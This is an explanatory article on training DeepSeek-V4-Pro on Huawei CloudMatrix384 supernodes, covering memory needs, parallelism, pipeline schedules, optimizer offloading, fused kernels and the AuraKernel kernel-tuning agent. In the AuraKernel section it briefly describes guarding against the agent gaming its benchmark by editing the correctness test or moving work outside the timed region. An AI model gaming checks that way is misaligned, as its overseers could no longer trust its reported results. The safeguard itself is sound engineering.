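DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take 3.2 TB in BF16. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's supernodes, confirms that each die has 64 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill fifty dies. The team had to divide the model among many more than that, and how it did so largely determined how long the dies spent exchanging data instead of computing.

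### How much memory the training needs

With AdamW, the optimizer the team used, the cluster stores five numbers for every parameter.

| Stored for each parameter | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Working weight | BF16 | 2 |
| Gradient | BF16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

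At 16 bytes per parameter, 1.6 trillion parameters take 25.6 TB of memory. Each die has 64 GB, so this fills 400 dies, or 200 chips in 25 nodes, a little more than half of a CloudMatrix384.

This is a minimum because it assumes that the cluster stores every number exactly once, spreads the numbers evenly and uses its memory for nothing else. It also assumes that the gradients stay in BF16. *SLAI T-Rex* describes kernels that return weight gradients in that format for one part of the model, but many training programs add up gradients in FP32 to avoid rounding errors. Using FP32 would raise the total to 18 bytes per parameter, or 450 dies.

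The 400 dies also leave no room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on how much text the cluster processes at once. The team seems to have saved memory by recomputing most of them. In its profiles, the operations that mix the model's four streams ran 896 times forward and 448 times backward. The kernels for position encoding and for the experts' activation function show the same two-to-one ratio. Full recomputation would produce this pattern, and the published settings for the smaller V4-Flash include it. Recomputing everything adds about a third to the arithmetic.

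Tom's Hardware reported a cluster of at least 1,000 chips, which is at least five times the minimum of 200, or at least two and a half times if the reported number counted dies. More chips finish the training sooner but need more memory in total, because groups of dies that work on different texts each keep their own weights and gradients. Each additional full copy of the weights and gradients takes another 6.4 TB.

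### Four ways to divide the work

According to 凤凰网科技, the team combined four kinds of parallelism, which differ in what they split and what data the dies must then exchange.

*Data parallelism* splits the batch among groups of dies, each with its own copy of the model. At the end of the step, the groups add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. This is a lot of data, since there is a gradient for every weight, but the groups exchange it only once per step. They can also divide the optimizer's numbers among themselves, so that each group updates only its own portion of the weights and sends the new values to the others.

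*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices inside a layer across dies. If two dies share a matrix, each multiplies its half by the input, and they must add their partial results before the layer can continue. They do this in every layer they share, for every text, in both the forward and the backward pass. The dies are often idle until the sum arrives, so engineers try to keep the number of dies sharing a matrix small.

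*Pipeline parallelism* splits the stack of layers into stages. The first group of dies runs the first few layers and passes its output to the second group, and so on. Gradients travel back through the stages in reverse order. Only neighboring stages communicate, and they send relatively little, but a stage cannot start until its neighbor has finished.

*Expert parallelism* spreads each layer's routed experts over a group of dies, so every token's data has to travel to its six experts and back. In this exchange, called an all-to-all, any die may have to send data to any other, and the amounts change each time with the router's choices.

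In the tuned V4-Pro system, each die took part in all four forms of parallelism. It belonged to one of eight pipeline stages, shared its attention matrices with one other die, held some of its stage's experts, and synchronized its gradients with dies that held the same weights. V4-Flash needed less division because its 284 billion parameters take only about 4.5 TB at 16 bytes each. The team's published settings for fine-tuning it use four pipeline stages, spread the experts over 32 dies, and don't split any matrices.

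### One training step before tuning

The team profiled a training step of V4-Pro with an ordinary division of the model, recording how long the dies spent in each kernel. Communication took 40.76 seconds, or 52.2% of all kernel time.

| Source of communication | Seconds | Share of communication | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 19.71 | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 14.95 | 36.7% | 19.2% |
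| Expert parallelism | 5.91 | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Total | 40.76 | 100% | 52.2% |

The reported times don't match exactly. If 40.76 seconds is 52.2% of the total, the total is about 78 seconds, which leaves about 37 for computation. Elsewhere the team gives 39.84 seconds for computation. Both computation figures are below 40.76 seconds, so the ranking doesn't change.

More importantly, these times include waiting, because a receiving kernel starts running before its data arrives and the profiler counts the wait as communication. The team attributes most of the pipeline time to dies waiting for an earlier stage, which a faster network would do little to shorten. The largest of these times combines tensor and data parallelism, so the profile doesn't show how much of it came from splitting matrices. Tensor parallelism probably accounts for most of it, because its exchanges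 happen in every layer, but the total may also include time that fast groups spent waiting for slow ones at the end of the step.

*SLAI T-Rex* divides the length of a step into four parts:

step time = computation + exposed communication + pipeline bubbles + other idle time.

Exposed communication is communication time that doesn't overlap with computation, and bubbles are periods when a pipeline stage has no work. The team can therefore save time without sending less data if the dies have something useful to compute while the data is in transit.

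### Why expert routing was cheap

Expert routing accounted for only about a seventh of the communication time in this training run, though it is often the main worry in training a large mixture of experts. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), an engineer's notes on DeepSeek's technical report, calculates the bandwidth routing needs from the size of an expert. A token is a list of *h* numbers, and an expert has an inner width *d* of 3,072. The expert needs 6*hd* operations to process one token. Sending the token takes *h* bytes in an 8-bit format, and returning the result takes 2*h* bytes in BF16. That makes 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte, so a connection of 1 GB per second is enough for about 6.1 TFLOPS of computing power.

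By this measure, a 910C chip running at its estimated peak of 750 TFLOPS would need about 120 GB per second for expert traffic, or about 160 GB per second if it sends tokens in BF16 as well. A standard 400-gigabit network card carries 50 GB per second, so expert routing could easily delay the computation on a cluster that connects its servers with one such card per chip.

The CloudMatrix384 avoids this with its Unified Bus network. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that this network has several times the bandwidth of RoCE, a common way of linking servers over Ethernet. Experts spread over 32 dies, as in V4-Flash, already occupy two nodes, but traffic between the nodes only has to pass through a second level of switches.

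The profile predates the team's tuning, so the short routing time was mostly due to the network. But routing's share of the step was small partly because the step was inefficient. If the team had removed every other delay and left routing at 5.91 seconds, it would have taken up about 22% of the 27-second step reported in June, so it was still worth hiding.

The fast network only connects chips within a supernode. With several supernodes, the natural arrangement is therefore to keep each group of experts within one supernode and use the slower network between supernodes for gradients, which the dies exchange once per step. Eight stages of 32 dies each would occupy 128 chips, so a complete copy of the model can easily fit in one supernode.

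### Less splitting in the attention layers

The team first reduced tensor parallelism. The tuned system splits the attention matrices between two dies, rather than splitting every matrix among four, and doesn't split individual experts.

This is possible because almost all of the parameters are in the routed experts. The experts that a token uses account for about 24 billion of its 49 billion active parameters, so attention and the other shared parts must hold the remaining 25 billion. Splitting those parts in two instead of four adds roughly 3 GB of weights and gradients per die. Each die also has to store larger activations, but the memory for the experts, which matters most, doesn't change.

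The saving in communication is larger. When four dies add up partial results by the usual method of passing pieces around a ring, each die sends one and a half times the size of the result. With two dies, each sends only the size of the result. Smaller groups also double the number of copies of the attention layers in a cluster of a given size, so each copy processes half as many texts. Together, these two effects cut each die's tensor traffic by two thirds. The chips also multiply large matrices more efficiently than small ones.

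Keeping the experts whole helps for the same reason. Each expert is fairly narrow, and cutting it into four would leave each die with small multiplications that use its matrix cores poorly. It would also require a second exchange to combine the results, in addition to the one that delivers the tokens. The team used *parallel folding*, a method from Nvidia's Megatron training software, to group the same dies one way for attention and another for the experts. A single all-to-all then delivers each token to a die that holds the complete expert.

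### Keeping eight pipeline stages busy

In a pipeline, the last stage can't start until the first texts have passed through all the others, and the first stage runs out of new texts before the last one has finished. To shorten these waits, the software cuts the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another. In the standard schedule, 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), each stage then alternates between the forward pass of one micro-batch and the backward pass of another. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle share of the step is

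(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1).

The number of attention-gradient kernels suggests 32 micro-batches per die. A second kernel, which only some layers use, ran 96 times, consistent with 32 runs for each of three layers. With eight stages and 32 micro-batches, the formula gives an idle share of 18%. In the profile, sending and receiving between stages took 19.2% of kernel time. The closeness of these figures supports the team's view that the dies spent most of that time waiting and little of it sending data.

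The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, but V4-Pro's 61 layers don't divide evenly into eight stages. Some stages must have at least eight layers while others have seven or fewer, and the different kinds of attention layer also take different amounts of time. The faster stages therefore have to wait for the slowest one.

The team replaced 1F1B with virtual pipeline parallelism (VPP), which gives each group of dies several short, separate runs of layers instead of a single long run. With two runs per group, the first group would have roughly the first four layers and another four from the middle of the model, and each micro-batch would pass through all eight groups twice. Each pass takes half as long, so the later groups start sooner, and the idle share in this example falls from 18% to about 10%. Two runs also require twice as many transfers between stages, but these add little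 time on a fast network.

Virtual stages also offset a side effect of splitting attention less. If each copy of the attention layers processes half as many texts, it has half as many micro-batches to fill the pipeline. With 16 micro-batches instead of 32, the idle share under 1F1B would rise from 18% to 30%. Virtual stages with two runs per group would bring it back to 18%.

The team also considered DualPipeV, a variant of a schedule DeepSeek developed for its own training. It overlaps the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so the dies can compute for one while exchanging expert data for the other. The team rejected it partly because of memory. Even under VPP, the profiled dies reserved 51.7 to 54.6 GB at their peak, leaving only about 9 to 12 GB free. The team argues that DualPipeV would keep two pieces of the model on each die, roughly doubling the memory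 for weights and gradients, and would also hold more activations. If each stage's experts were spread across 32 dies, their weights and gradients would take about 24 GB per die, so a second set would not fit.

This argument applies better to the original DualPipe, which keeps two copies of the weights. DualPipeV keeps only one. Each die still holds two pieces of the model, but each is half as large, much as with virtual stages, so the claimed doubling is doubtful. The team may have found in practice that DualPipeV didn't fit, but it reports no test.

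The team's other argument for its schedule is stronger. DualPipeV is mainly meant to hide the expert exchange, which took only 7.6% of kernel time in the profile, while waiting between stages took more than twice as much. The team chose a schedule that reduced this waiting, and it plans to study the choice further.

### Work to fill the routing wait

The team found a less resource-intensive way to hide some of the routing delay. Before the dies can exchange tokens, the software has to calculate how many each die will send to every other die, which depends on how the router assigns those particular tokens. The dies wait during this calculation.

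The shared expert processes every token and needs only the layer's input, so it doesn't depend on the router. The team moved the shared expert's forward computation so that it runs during the wait. The die does the same work as before, only earlier, and needs no extra copy of the model.

The exchange itself now runs in the background, both when tokens go out to the experts and when the results come back. The software waits for the data only when the next operation needs it. If this hid the entire 5.91 seconds, the profiled step would be about 8% shorter. Any gain from filling the wait before the exchange would be additional, because the profile counts that wait as idle time, not communication.

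### Moving the optimizer's numbers to host memory

The optimizer's three numbers take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, or 19.2 TB in total, but the dies use them only at the end of each step. For the rest of the step, they can stay in host memory, the memory of the node's ordinary processors. Only the 6.4 TB of weights and gradients then has to stay on the dies, which lowers the minimum number of dies from 400 to 100.

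The simple version of this method, a *swap optimizer*, copies the numbers to the die, updates them and then copies them back. It is slow because the die computes nothing during the copying. If 1,024 dies divided the 19.2 TB equally, each would have to fetch about 19 GB and return the same amount at every step.

The team's version divides the numbers into chunks. While the die updates one chunk, the next is being copied in from host memory and the previous one is being copied back. With this method, called *double buffering*, the update takes about as long as the slower of copying and computing, instead of the sum of both. Larger chunks make copying more efficient because they need fewer separate transfers, but they take more memory on the die.

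The CloudMatrix384 suits this method. Zuo and colleagues describe a node's Kunpeng processors as being on the same Unified Bus network as its chips, and according to the Huawei Cloud paper, the processors can reach all eight chips with the same delay. In many other servers, half of the chips are farther from a given processor's memory, so transfers to them take longer.

*SLAI T-Rex* doesn't report how much memory the swap optimizer freed or how long the copying took. The team says the freed memory can hold more activations, which allows larger micro-batches and less recomputation. However, in a profile taken after the team merged many small kernels, the forward versions of the merged kernels ran twice as often as the backward versions, which suggests that the team was still recomputing activations.

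### From 11.67% to 34.22%

*SLAI T-Rex* sorts the improvements into three groups and adds them in order: a better division of the model, "NPU-CPU co-optimization", and faster kernels. The second group probably includes the swap optimizer, which needs the dies and the host processors to work together. Together, the three groups raised the MFU by 22.55 percentage points.

The profile shows that reducing communication could account for only part of this gain. Eliminating all 40.76 seconds of communication would have shortened the step from about 78 seconds to 37 and raised the MFU from 11.67% to about 24%. To reach 34.22%, the dies also had to finish their computation at least 1.4 times as fast. Faster computation alone would not have been enough either, because the original 40.76 seconds of communication was longer than the whole tuned step.

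Some of the extra computing speed belongs to the first group rather than to the rewritten kernels, because splitting attention less gives the matrix cores larger matrices, which they process more efficiently. These limits also assume that the profile shows the system at 11.67%, as the match with the June step time suggests.

The most likely candidate for the unnamed baseline recipe is MindSpeed LLM, Huawei's open-source toolkit for pre-training and fine-tuning language models on Ascend chips, which the team used to fine-tune V4-Flash. Another possibility is TorchTitan-NPU, the second program the team used for continued pre-training. The profile shows that the baseline used the standard 1F1B schedule, and the baseline probably split the matrices among four dies.

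Whichever program it was, its recipe for V4-Pro was new. The model had been public for only six weeks when the city announced an MFU above 30%, so developers had had little time to adapt a general toolkit to the model's unusual attention and hyper-connections. Part of the threefold gain is therefore the usual improvement from tuning a first working version, and later versions of the public software may start well above 11.67%.

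## Rewriting the slow operations

Computation was slow as well as communication. In the training step that the team profiled before tuning, the dies spent about 40 seconds computing, and for most of that time their fastest circuits, which multiply matrices, were little used. In response, the team both built an AI agent to tune the slowest kernels and merged long chains of small kernels into single larger ones.

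### How an Ascend die computes

Each die has 24 matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, and 48 simpler cores, which it calls vector cores. According to Huawei's *Basic Architecture*, a guide for developers, a cube core multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of FP16 numbers at a time. A vector core applies one operation, such as an addition, to many numbers at once. Every core also has a scalar unit, a small processor that calculates memory addresses, handles loops and branches, and passes instructions to the other units. The scalar unit is weak, so Huawei advises programmers to give it as little work as possible.

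The cores compute on data in their own small buffers, not in the die's 64 GB of main memory. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on faster attention for Ascend chips, lists the sizes. A cube core has 64 KB for each of its two inputs, 128 KB for results and 512 KB for data it will soon need again. A vector core has a single working space of 192 KB, the Unified Buffer. For comparison, the four streams that V4-Pro carries for one token take 56 KB in BF16. A kernel therefore has to cut large arrays into pieces, called tiles, and process them one after another. For a vector operation, each tile goes through three steps:

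1. A transfer engine copies the tile from main memory into the Unified Buffer.
2. The vector unit computes and leaves its result in the same buffer.
3. Another transfer engine copies the result back to main memory.

Each engine and each computing unit has its own queue of instructions, so the three steps can overlap. While the vector unit works on one tile, the next is arriving and the previous one is leaving. Huawei's *Programming Paradigm* compares this to a production line. The hardware doesn't check that a tile has arrived before the vector unit starts on it, so the program has to set a flag when the copy is complete and make the vector unit wait for that flag. Huawei's standard programming tools insert most of these flags, but programmers sometimes have to place them by hand.

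The cube and vector cores share no buffer, so they can exchange data only through main memory and the cache in front of it, as *AMLA* explains. This is awkward for attention, which alternates between multiplying matrices and operating on individual numbers, because its intermediate results have to move repeatedly between the two kinds of core.

Main memory is slow compared with the cores. It delivers 1.6 TB per second to each die, and at the estimated peak of 375 TFLOPS, the matrix cores could perform about 230 operations in the time needed to read one byte. The cores can stay busy when multiplying large matrices, because each number is used many times. When two arrays are added, each number is used only once, so the time depends almost entirely on how many bytes have to move.

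Nvidia's chips also have matrix units and small fast memories, and their programmers also work in tiles, but the hardware handles more of the memory access automatically. A CUDA thread can read from any memory address, caches keep recently used data nearby, and when one group of threads is waiting for memory, the chip switches to another. *Ascend-RaBitQ* (2026), a paper on similarity search, also contrasts the automatic caches of GPUs with the buffers that software must manage on Ascend. A simple first version of a kernel is therefore likely to lose more speed on Ascend than on Nvidia.

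CUDA isn't easy either. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes kernels for Nvidia's chips as notoriously hard to tune, and *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) likens Ascend's programming interface to CUDA. Huawei (2026) admitted in tutorial slides about its newer Atlas 950 that "low-level programming is a bit complicated".

The larger difference may be in how much code already exists. Engineers have published many fast CUDA kernels, which others can reuse and language models have learned from to write more. They have published far fewer for Ascend. V4-Pro also has new kinds of attention and routing. Gao and colleagues point out that each new family of models brings such changes, and that someone then has to work out the tiles and the schedule again.

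### Where the compute time went

The profiled step had 206,503 kernel launches, not counting communication, with a combined running time of 39.84 seconds. *SLAI T-Rex* divides this time among the kernels as follows.

| Operation | Launches | Average time | Share of kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 224 | 27.6 ms | 16.86% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 5,600 | 0.84 ms | 12.77% |
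| Matrix multiplication in the experts | 1,344 | 2.6 ms | 9.50% |
| Three other kinds of matrix multiplication | 2,240 | 1.8 ms | 11.04% |
| Conversion between number formats | 40,063 | 0.055 ms | 6.02% |
| Gradient of the attention indexer | 96 | 21.1 ms | 5.52% |
| Addition | 16,579 | 0.12 ms | 5.40% |
| 92 other kinds | 140,357 | 0.086 ms | 32.88% |

The shares are percentages of a slightly smaller total, about 36.7 seconds. Backward attention has a 16.86% share and took 6.2 seconds, calculated by multiplying its launches by their average time. The total may be smaller because the team calculated the shares from the time the cores were busy.

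In the backward pass of sparse attention, the vector units were computing for only 9.5% of the time and the matrix units for about 10%. Huawei's profiler measures this as the share of total cycles that a unit spends on its own instructions. The kernel spent much more time moving data, because each token uses its own selection of stored entries. It has to collect those entries from different places in memory, calculate their gradients and add the results back in the same places. The bottleneck was different in the gradient kernel of the indexer, the part of the model that scores entries to select the ones each token uses. There, the weak scalar unit was busy 96% of the time, largely calculating addresses.

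The matrix multiplications were more efficient. In the experts, the matrix units were multiplying 86.8% of the time, so rewriting the kernel would gain little. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Ascend chips for scientific computing, notes that these units are fast only when the work comes in regular tiles with enough arithmetic per byte. An expert's work meets both conditions.

Most of the remaining launches were short. According to the team, 58% of all launches lasted less than 20 microseconds, and these made up only 2.2% of the time. That is about 120,000 launches averaging 7 microseconds, or 0.8 seconds in total, so removing them all would hardly shorten the computation. They may also cause delays that don't appear in these figures, because the host processor has to launch each kernel and a die can sit idle while it waits for the next one. But launches in a step of about 80 seconds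 come every 0.4 milliseconds on average, so the host could probably keep up most of the time.

Medium-sized kernels took up far more time. Conversions averaged 55 microseconds each and additions 119, and together they took more time than the matrix multiplications in the experts. They do almost no arithmetic. Across all kernels that ran on vector cores, the vector units computed for about 15% of the time, while the engines that load data were busy for 68% and those that store it for 40%.

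These kernels come from the way engineers write models. Most use PyTorch, a programming library that normally executes a model one operation at a time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how Huawei's adapter for PyTorch maps each operation onto a CANN kernel. A one-line formula can thus become a dozen kernels, each of which reads its input from main memory and writes its output back. PyTorch also generates the backward pass automatically, which tends to produce even longer chains of kernels.

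DeepSeek had the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's design would have produced hundreds of small operations, and that DeepSeek replaced most of them with its own larger kernels. The fragmentation therefore comes mainly from V4's design and PyTorch rather than the Ascend chip, but the Shenzhen team still had to solve it again for Ascend.

### AuraKernel

For the largest kernels, the team built AuraKernel, a program in which a language model edits kernel code and tests the result on real Ascend chips. Others have built similar agents, such as the one in *AscendCraft* (2026), which writes Ascend kernels. The team wanted AuraKernel to start from a working kernel and speed it up for the array sizes and memory limits of an actual training run.

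The process begins with a solver, a program that finds the best choice under given constraints, instead of a language model. It chooses the tile sizes and related settings, which the team calls *p*, to solve

minimize over *p*: max{*T*(MTE1), *T*(MTE2), *T*(MAC), *T*(FixPipe), *T*(scalar)}.

Each *T* is the time one pipeline stage takes with those settings. MTE2 loads data from main memory, and MTE1 moves it between the buffers of a matrix core. MAC is the multiplication, FixPipe writes out the results, and the scalar unit handles control. The formula takes the maximum because the stages overlap. If loading a tile takes 10 microseconds and multiplying it takes 4, a full pipeline completes one tile every 10 microseconds, and faster multiplication wouldn't help. The hardware also limits the settings, because tiles must fit in the buffers and transfers must start at permitted addresses.

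To estimate the times, the team ran many array shapes and layouts on the chip and fitted how many clock cycles each kind of transfer and calculation takes. This timing model is least accurate for the shared cache, where it only roughly predicts how often data will already be present. On ordinary matrix multiplication, better tile sizes alone cut the running time by 6.55%. The solver also identifies the slowest stage, so the language model doesn't waste attempts on parts that don't limit the kernel's speed.

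Next, AuraKernel searches for changes to the code. It uses K-Search, a method that Cao and colleagues developed at UC Berkeley for Nvidia kernels. Many earlier systems asked a language model for a new version of a program and kept it if it ran faster. Such a system can throw away a good idea because the first attempt has a bug, or because the idea only pays off after a second change. K-Search keeps a tree of ideas separate from the code that carries them out. The starting kernel is the root, the branches are general directions such as loading less data, and the leaves are specific edits. AuraKernel chooses the leaf with the highest value of

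confidence × predicted gain + κ√(ln(1 + *N*) ÷ (1 + *n*)) − γ × difficulty,

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that leaf, *N* is the number of tries overall, and κ and γ are fixed weights. The middle term favors ideas that the agent has neglected. Cao and colleagues' own version simply takes the idea that the language model rates highest.

AuraKernel then compiles each edited kernel and runs it against a correctness test that the agent can read but not change. It times the kernels that pass, and replaces the current best version only if a new one is at least 2% faster, because smaller differences could be measurement noise. The team also forbade the agent to move calculations outside the timed part of the program, which would have improved the score without saving any work. If an idea fails or stops producing gains, the search returns to an earlier working version and tries another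 branch. AuraKernel also raises its confidence in related ideas when an edit gains more than one and a half times what the model predicted, and lowers it when the edit gains less than half the prediction.

Finally, AuraKernel stores each success as a *skill*, which consists of the kernel's profile before the edit, the change in the profile, and the edit. When it later works on a kernel with a similar profile, it gives the skill to the language model as a suggestion. The team writes that fixed collections of expert advice tended to narrow the agent's search on Ascend, and that skills the agent learned from its own tests worked better. The team reports no experiment that compares the two, or that runs the search without the solver, so it is unclear which parts of AuraKernel matter most.

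### What AuraKernel achieved

The team reports these gains for individual kernels. "Fourfold" and "128-fold" refer to the compression in V4-Pro's two main kinds of attention layer.

| Kernel | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention backward, 128-fold | 32.9 ms | 26.5 ms | 1.24 |
| Sparse attention backward, fourfold | 24.3 ms | 20.1 ms | 1.21 |
| Sparse attention forward, 128-fold | 0.88 ms | 0.72 ms | 1.23 |
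| Sparse attention forward, fourfold | 4.17 ms | 3.83 ms | 1.09 |
| Indexer gradient, full path | 20.7 ms | 17.9 ms | 1.16 |
| Indexer gradient, sparse path | 7.22 ms | 5.97 ms | 1.21 |
| RMS normalization forward | 20.9 ms | 1.76 ms | 11.90 |
| RMS normalization backward | 27.7 ms | 8.09 ms | 3.42 |

In backward attention, the sets of 1,024 entries chosen by neighboring tokens overlapped by about 99.8%, but the original kernel collected the entries again for every token. AuraKernel's version is faster because it handles several neighboring tokens together and reads the compressed record straight through, ignoring the entries that a token didn't choose. It also passes the largest intermediate results from the matrix cores to the vector cores in BF16 instead of FP32, which halves that traffic but loses some precision. The team checked the size of the gradients and the stability of the loss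 to make sure that the lower precision did no harm.

This method suits fairly short texts. A text of 8,192 tokens, the size the team used to test another of these kernels, has only 2,048 entries after fourfold compression, and at most 1,024 of them are available to tokens in the first half. The entries selected for neighboring tokens are then bound to be nearly the same, so reading all the available entries wastes little work. A text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries, and reading them all would defeat the purpose of sparse attention.

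Backward attention also remains slow, although tuning made it 1.24 times faster. The backward pass of an operation normally takes two or three times as long as the forward pass. In the layers with 128-fold compression, it took 37 times as long both before and after tuning. It also takes longer there than in the layers with fourfold compression, although there are far fewer entries to read. These figures suggest that a better design could be several times faster.

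In a separate campaign, AuraKernel tuned 14 smaller operators written in Triton, a Python-based language whose compiler generates the code for a particular chip. They became 2.06 times as fast on average. Much of that average comes from the forward pass of RMS normalization (rescaling a row of numbers by its typical size), which became 11.9 times as fast. If 2.06 is a simple mean, the twelve operators other than the two for RMS normalization became only about 13% faster on average. That fits the team's remark that operators already running as fast as memory allowed improved by only a few percent.

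The 11.9-fold gain is also partly due to a poor starting version. The test array takes up 537 MB, which a die can read from memory in about a third of a millisecond, but the old kernel needed 20.9 milliseconds. It looped over the attention heads one at a time, with the scalar unit busy and the vector unit mostly idle. The new version handles many rows and heads at once. *SLAI T-Rex* is inconsistent about which version of this kernel AuraKernel started from. One passage describes tuning within Triton, while another describes further tuning of a version the team had already rewritten in AscendC, Huawei's kernel language.

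### Merging kernels: the example of limited SwiGLU

The team replaced the long chains of smaller kernels with fused kernels, each of which does the work of a whole chain. The data enters a core's buffer once, goes through every step there, and returns to main memory once. The arithmetic is the same, so the saving comes from moving less data.

Limited SwiGLU is a good example. Each expert in V4-Pro multiplies its input by two matrices, which produces two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The expert uses *a* as a gate that controls how much of *b* passes through:

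output = *a*′ × σ(*a*′) × *b*′,

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), *a*′ is *a* with values above 10 cut to 10, and *b*′ is *b* with values cut to the range from −10 to 10. DeepSeek introduced these limits because extreme values in the experts had been disrupting its pre-training. It thinks that the plain function is already too costly, and has proposed that future models use one without exponentials or divisions, which can hold up the matrix multiplications around it.

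In PyTorch's standard mode, the forward pass of this formula took six kernels, which wrote the limits out as arrays in main memory and joined the two trimmed lists into a new one. The team's fused kernel does all of this inside the Unified Buffer. The time per call fell from 1,652 to 186 microseconds, and the total for the step fell from 1.480 to 0.167 seconds, making it 8.86 times as fast. Since the number of kernels fell only sixfold, the old ones must have moved more data on average than the new one does.

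The backward pass had a longer chain of 13 kernels per call. For an incoming gradient *g*, the formulas are

gradient of *a* = *g* × *b*′ × [σ(*a*′) + *a*′σ(*a*′)(1 − σ(*a*′))], or zero where *a* is above 10,

gradient of *b* = *g* × *a*′σ(*a*′), or zero where *b* is outside its range.

PyTorch applied the two "or zero" conditions by comparing whole arrays with the limits, storing the yes-or-no results, and using them to select values in further passes. The fused kernel applies the conditions as it goes. It also computes the gradient for the router's weights, because the numbers needed are already in the buffer. The kernel cut the total time from 0.805 to 0.246 seconds. The team checked the formulas algebraically and compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's gradients, including for values exactly at the limits. The report gives two different times for the old backward chain, about 401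 microseconds per call in one place and 1,797 in its table of results, and doesn't explain the difference.

The team also fused operations in two other parts of the model. One was rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle. Each attention layer uses it in three places, and the team wrote one forward and one backward kernel for all three. The old code recalculated the sines and cosines every time, but they depend only on position, so the team stored them after the first step.

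The other was the hyper-connections that mix V4-Pro's four streams. One line of Python had converted the streams from BF16 to FP32 at the start, which doubled the data that every later kernel had to load. The new kernels load BF16 and convert it inside the core, so sums still have FP32 precision. This change removed about 0.4 seconds of conversions. The team also replaced generic Triton kernels in this part with AscendC versions, which made another RMS normalization 7.5 times as fast.

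### A sixth of the compute time

The table below gives the results for all seven groups of operations the team fused. A launch here is any kernel in the group, including some that remained after fusion.

| Group | Launches | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections, before the layer, forward | 14,336 → 8,064 | 1.287 s | 0.425 s | 3.03 |
| Hyper-connections, before the layer, backward | 21,504 → 17,920 | 1.913 s | 1.019 s | 1.88 |
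| Hyper-connections, after the layer, forward | 7,168 → 3,584 | 1.710 s | 0.624 s | 2.74 |
| Limited SwiGLU, forward | 5,376 → 896 | 1.480 s | 0.167 s | 8.86 |
| Limited SwiGLU, backward | 5,824 → 448 | 0.805 s | 0.246 s | 3.27 |
| Position encoding, forward | 14,208 → 2,176 | 1.421 s | 0.611 s | 2.33 |
| Position encoding, backward | 15,744 → 2,176 | 1.599 s | 0.451 s | 3.54 |
| Total | 84,160 → 35,264 | 10.215 s | 3.543 s | 2.88 |

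Fusion saved 6.7 seconds, about a sixth of the 39.84 seconds of computation in the profile. This comparison assumes that both sets of figures describe the same kind of step, which seems likely because both come from steps with 1,024 sequences and the numbers of calls match. For example, the backward kernels for hyper-connections ran 448 times, twice as often as those for attention, as they would if each layer used hyper-connections once around attention and once around the experts.

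The time taken by the three groups of hyper-connection kernels fell from 4.9 to 2.1 seconds. DeepSeek reports that its own fused kernels and other measures limited the overhead of hyper-connections to 6.7% of a pipeline stage's time. The Shenzhen team may have come close to that figure, but it hasn't yet fused the backward pass of the part that follows each layer, and the table omits that part.

AuraKernel's work on attention saved less time. Backward attention took 6.2 seconds in the profile, so a speedup of 1.21 to 1.24 times saves about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and the faster indexer gradient saves another 0.3 seconds. That brings the total for both methods to roughly 8 seconds. AuraKernel's other gains are harder to add to this total because some involve the same hyper-connection and normalization code that the team fused.

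On its own, saving 8 seconds would have shortened a step of about 80 seconds by a tenth and raised the MFU from 11.67% to about 13%. The rest of the 2.93-fold gain, which brought the MFU to 34.22%, depended on the changes to how the team divided the model among the dies.

The same 8 seconds matter much more once communication time has been cut. Without the faster kernels, the tuned step would take 35 seconds instead of 27, so by that measure they made training about 1.3 times as fast. They don't account for all of the faster computation, because subtracting 8 seconds from the original 39.84 seconds of computation leaves about 32, which is longer than the entire tuned step. Splitting the attention layers less produced larger matrices, which probably made up part of the difference. The remaining time in backward attention, about 5 seconds, would now be almost a fifth of the step, up from less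 than a tenth before tuning.

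## How efficient the training was

An MFU of 34.22% means the cluster did useful arithmetic at about a third of its peak speed. No cluster gets close to 100%. Even on large INT8 matrix multiplications within a single die, Zuo and colleagues measured only 77 to 83% of peak.

Engineers calculate MFU rather than reading it off the chip, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains. The result therefore depends on how they count arithmetic operations and which peak speed they assume. The Shenzhen team did not disclose its counting method or the peak speed it assumed.

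MFU is also relative to the chip's own peak. Nvidia's GB200 has a BF16 peak of about 2,500 TFLOPS per chip, so at about 10% MFU it would match a 910C running at 34%. MFU therefore measures how well a team has used its chips, but it can't be used to compare the speed, cost or power use of different chips.

### From MFU to tokens per second

The team didn't publish the system's throughput, but the model FLOPS utilization (MFU) allows an estimate. At 34.22% of a 750 TFLOPS peak, each chip does about 257 trillion useful operations per second. V4-Pro needs 294 billion operations per token, so each chip would process about 873 tokens per second, and a thousand chips about 873,000.

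The peak speed is uncertain. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei's SuperPods, uses a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per "chip". That is close to half of 750 TFLOPS, so "chip" must mean a die here, and a full 910C would have a peak of about 706 TFLOPS. A clock speed of 1.8 GHz instead of 1.9 GHz would explain the difference. Huawei may also sell more than one version of the 910C, since *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes several variants of both the older 910B and the newer 950. With the lower peak, the estimate for a thousand chips falls to about 822,000 tokens per second.

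### How many chips the step time implies

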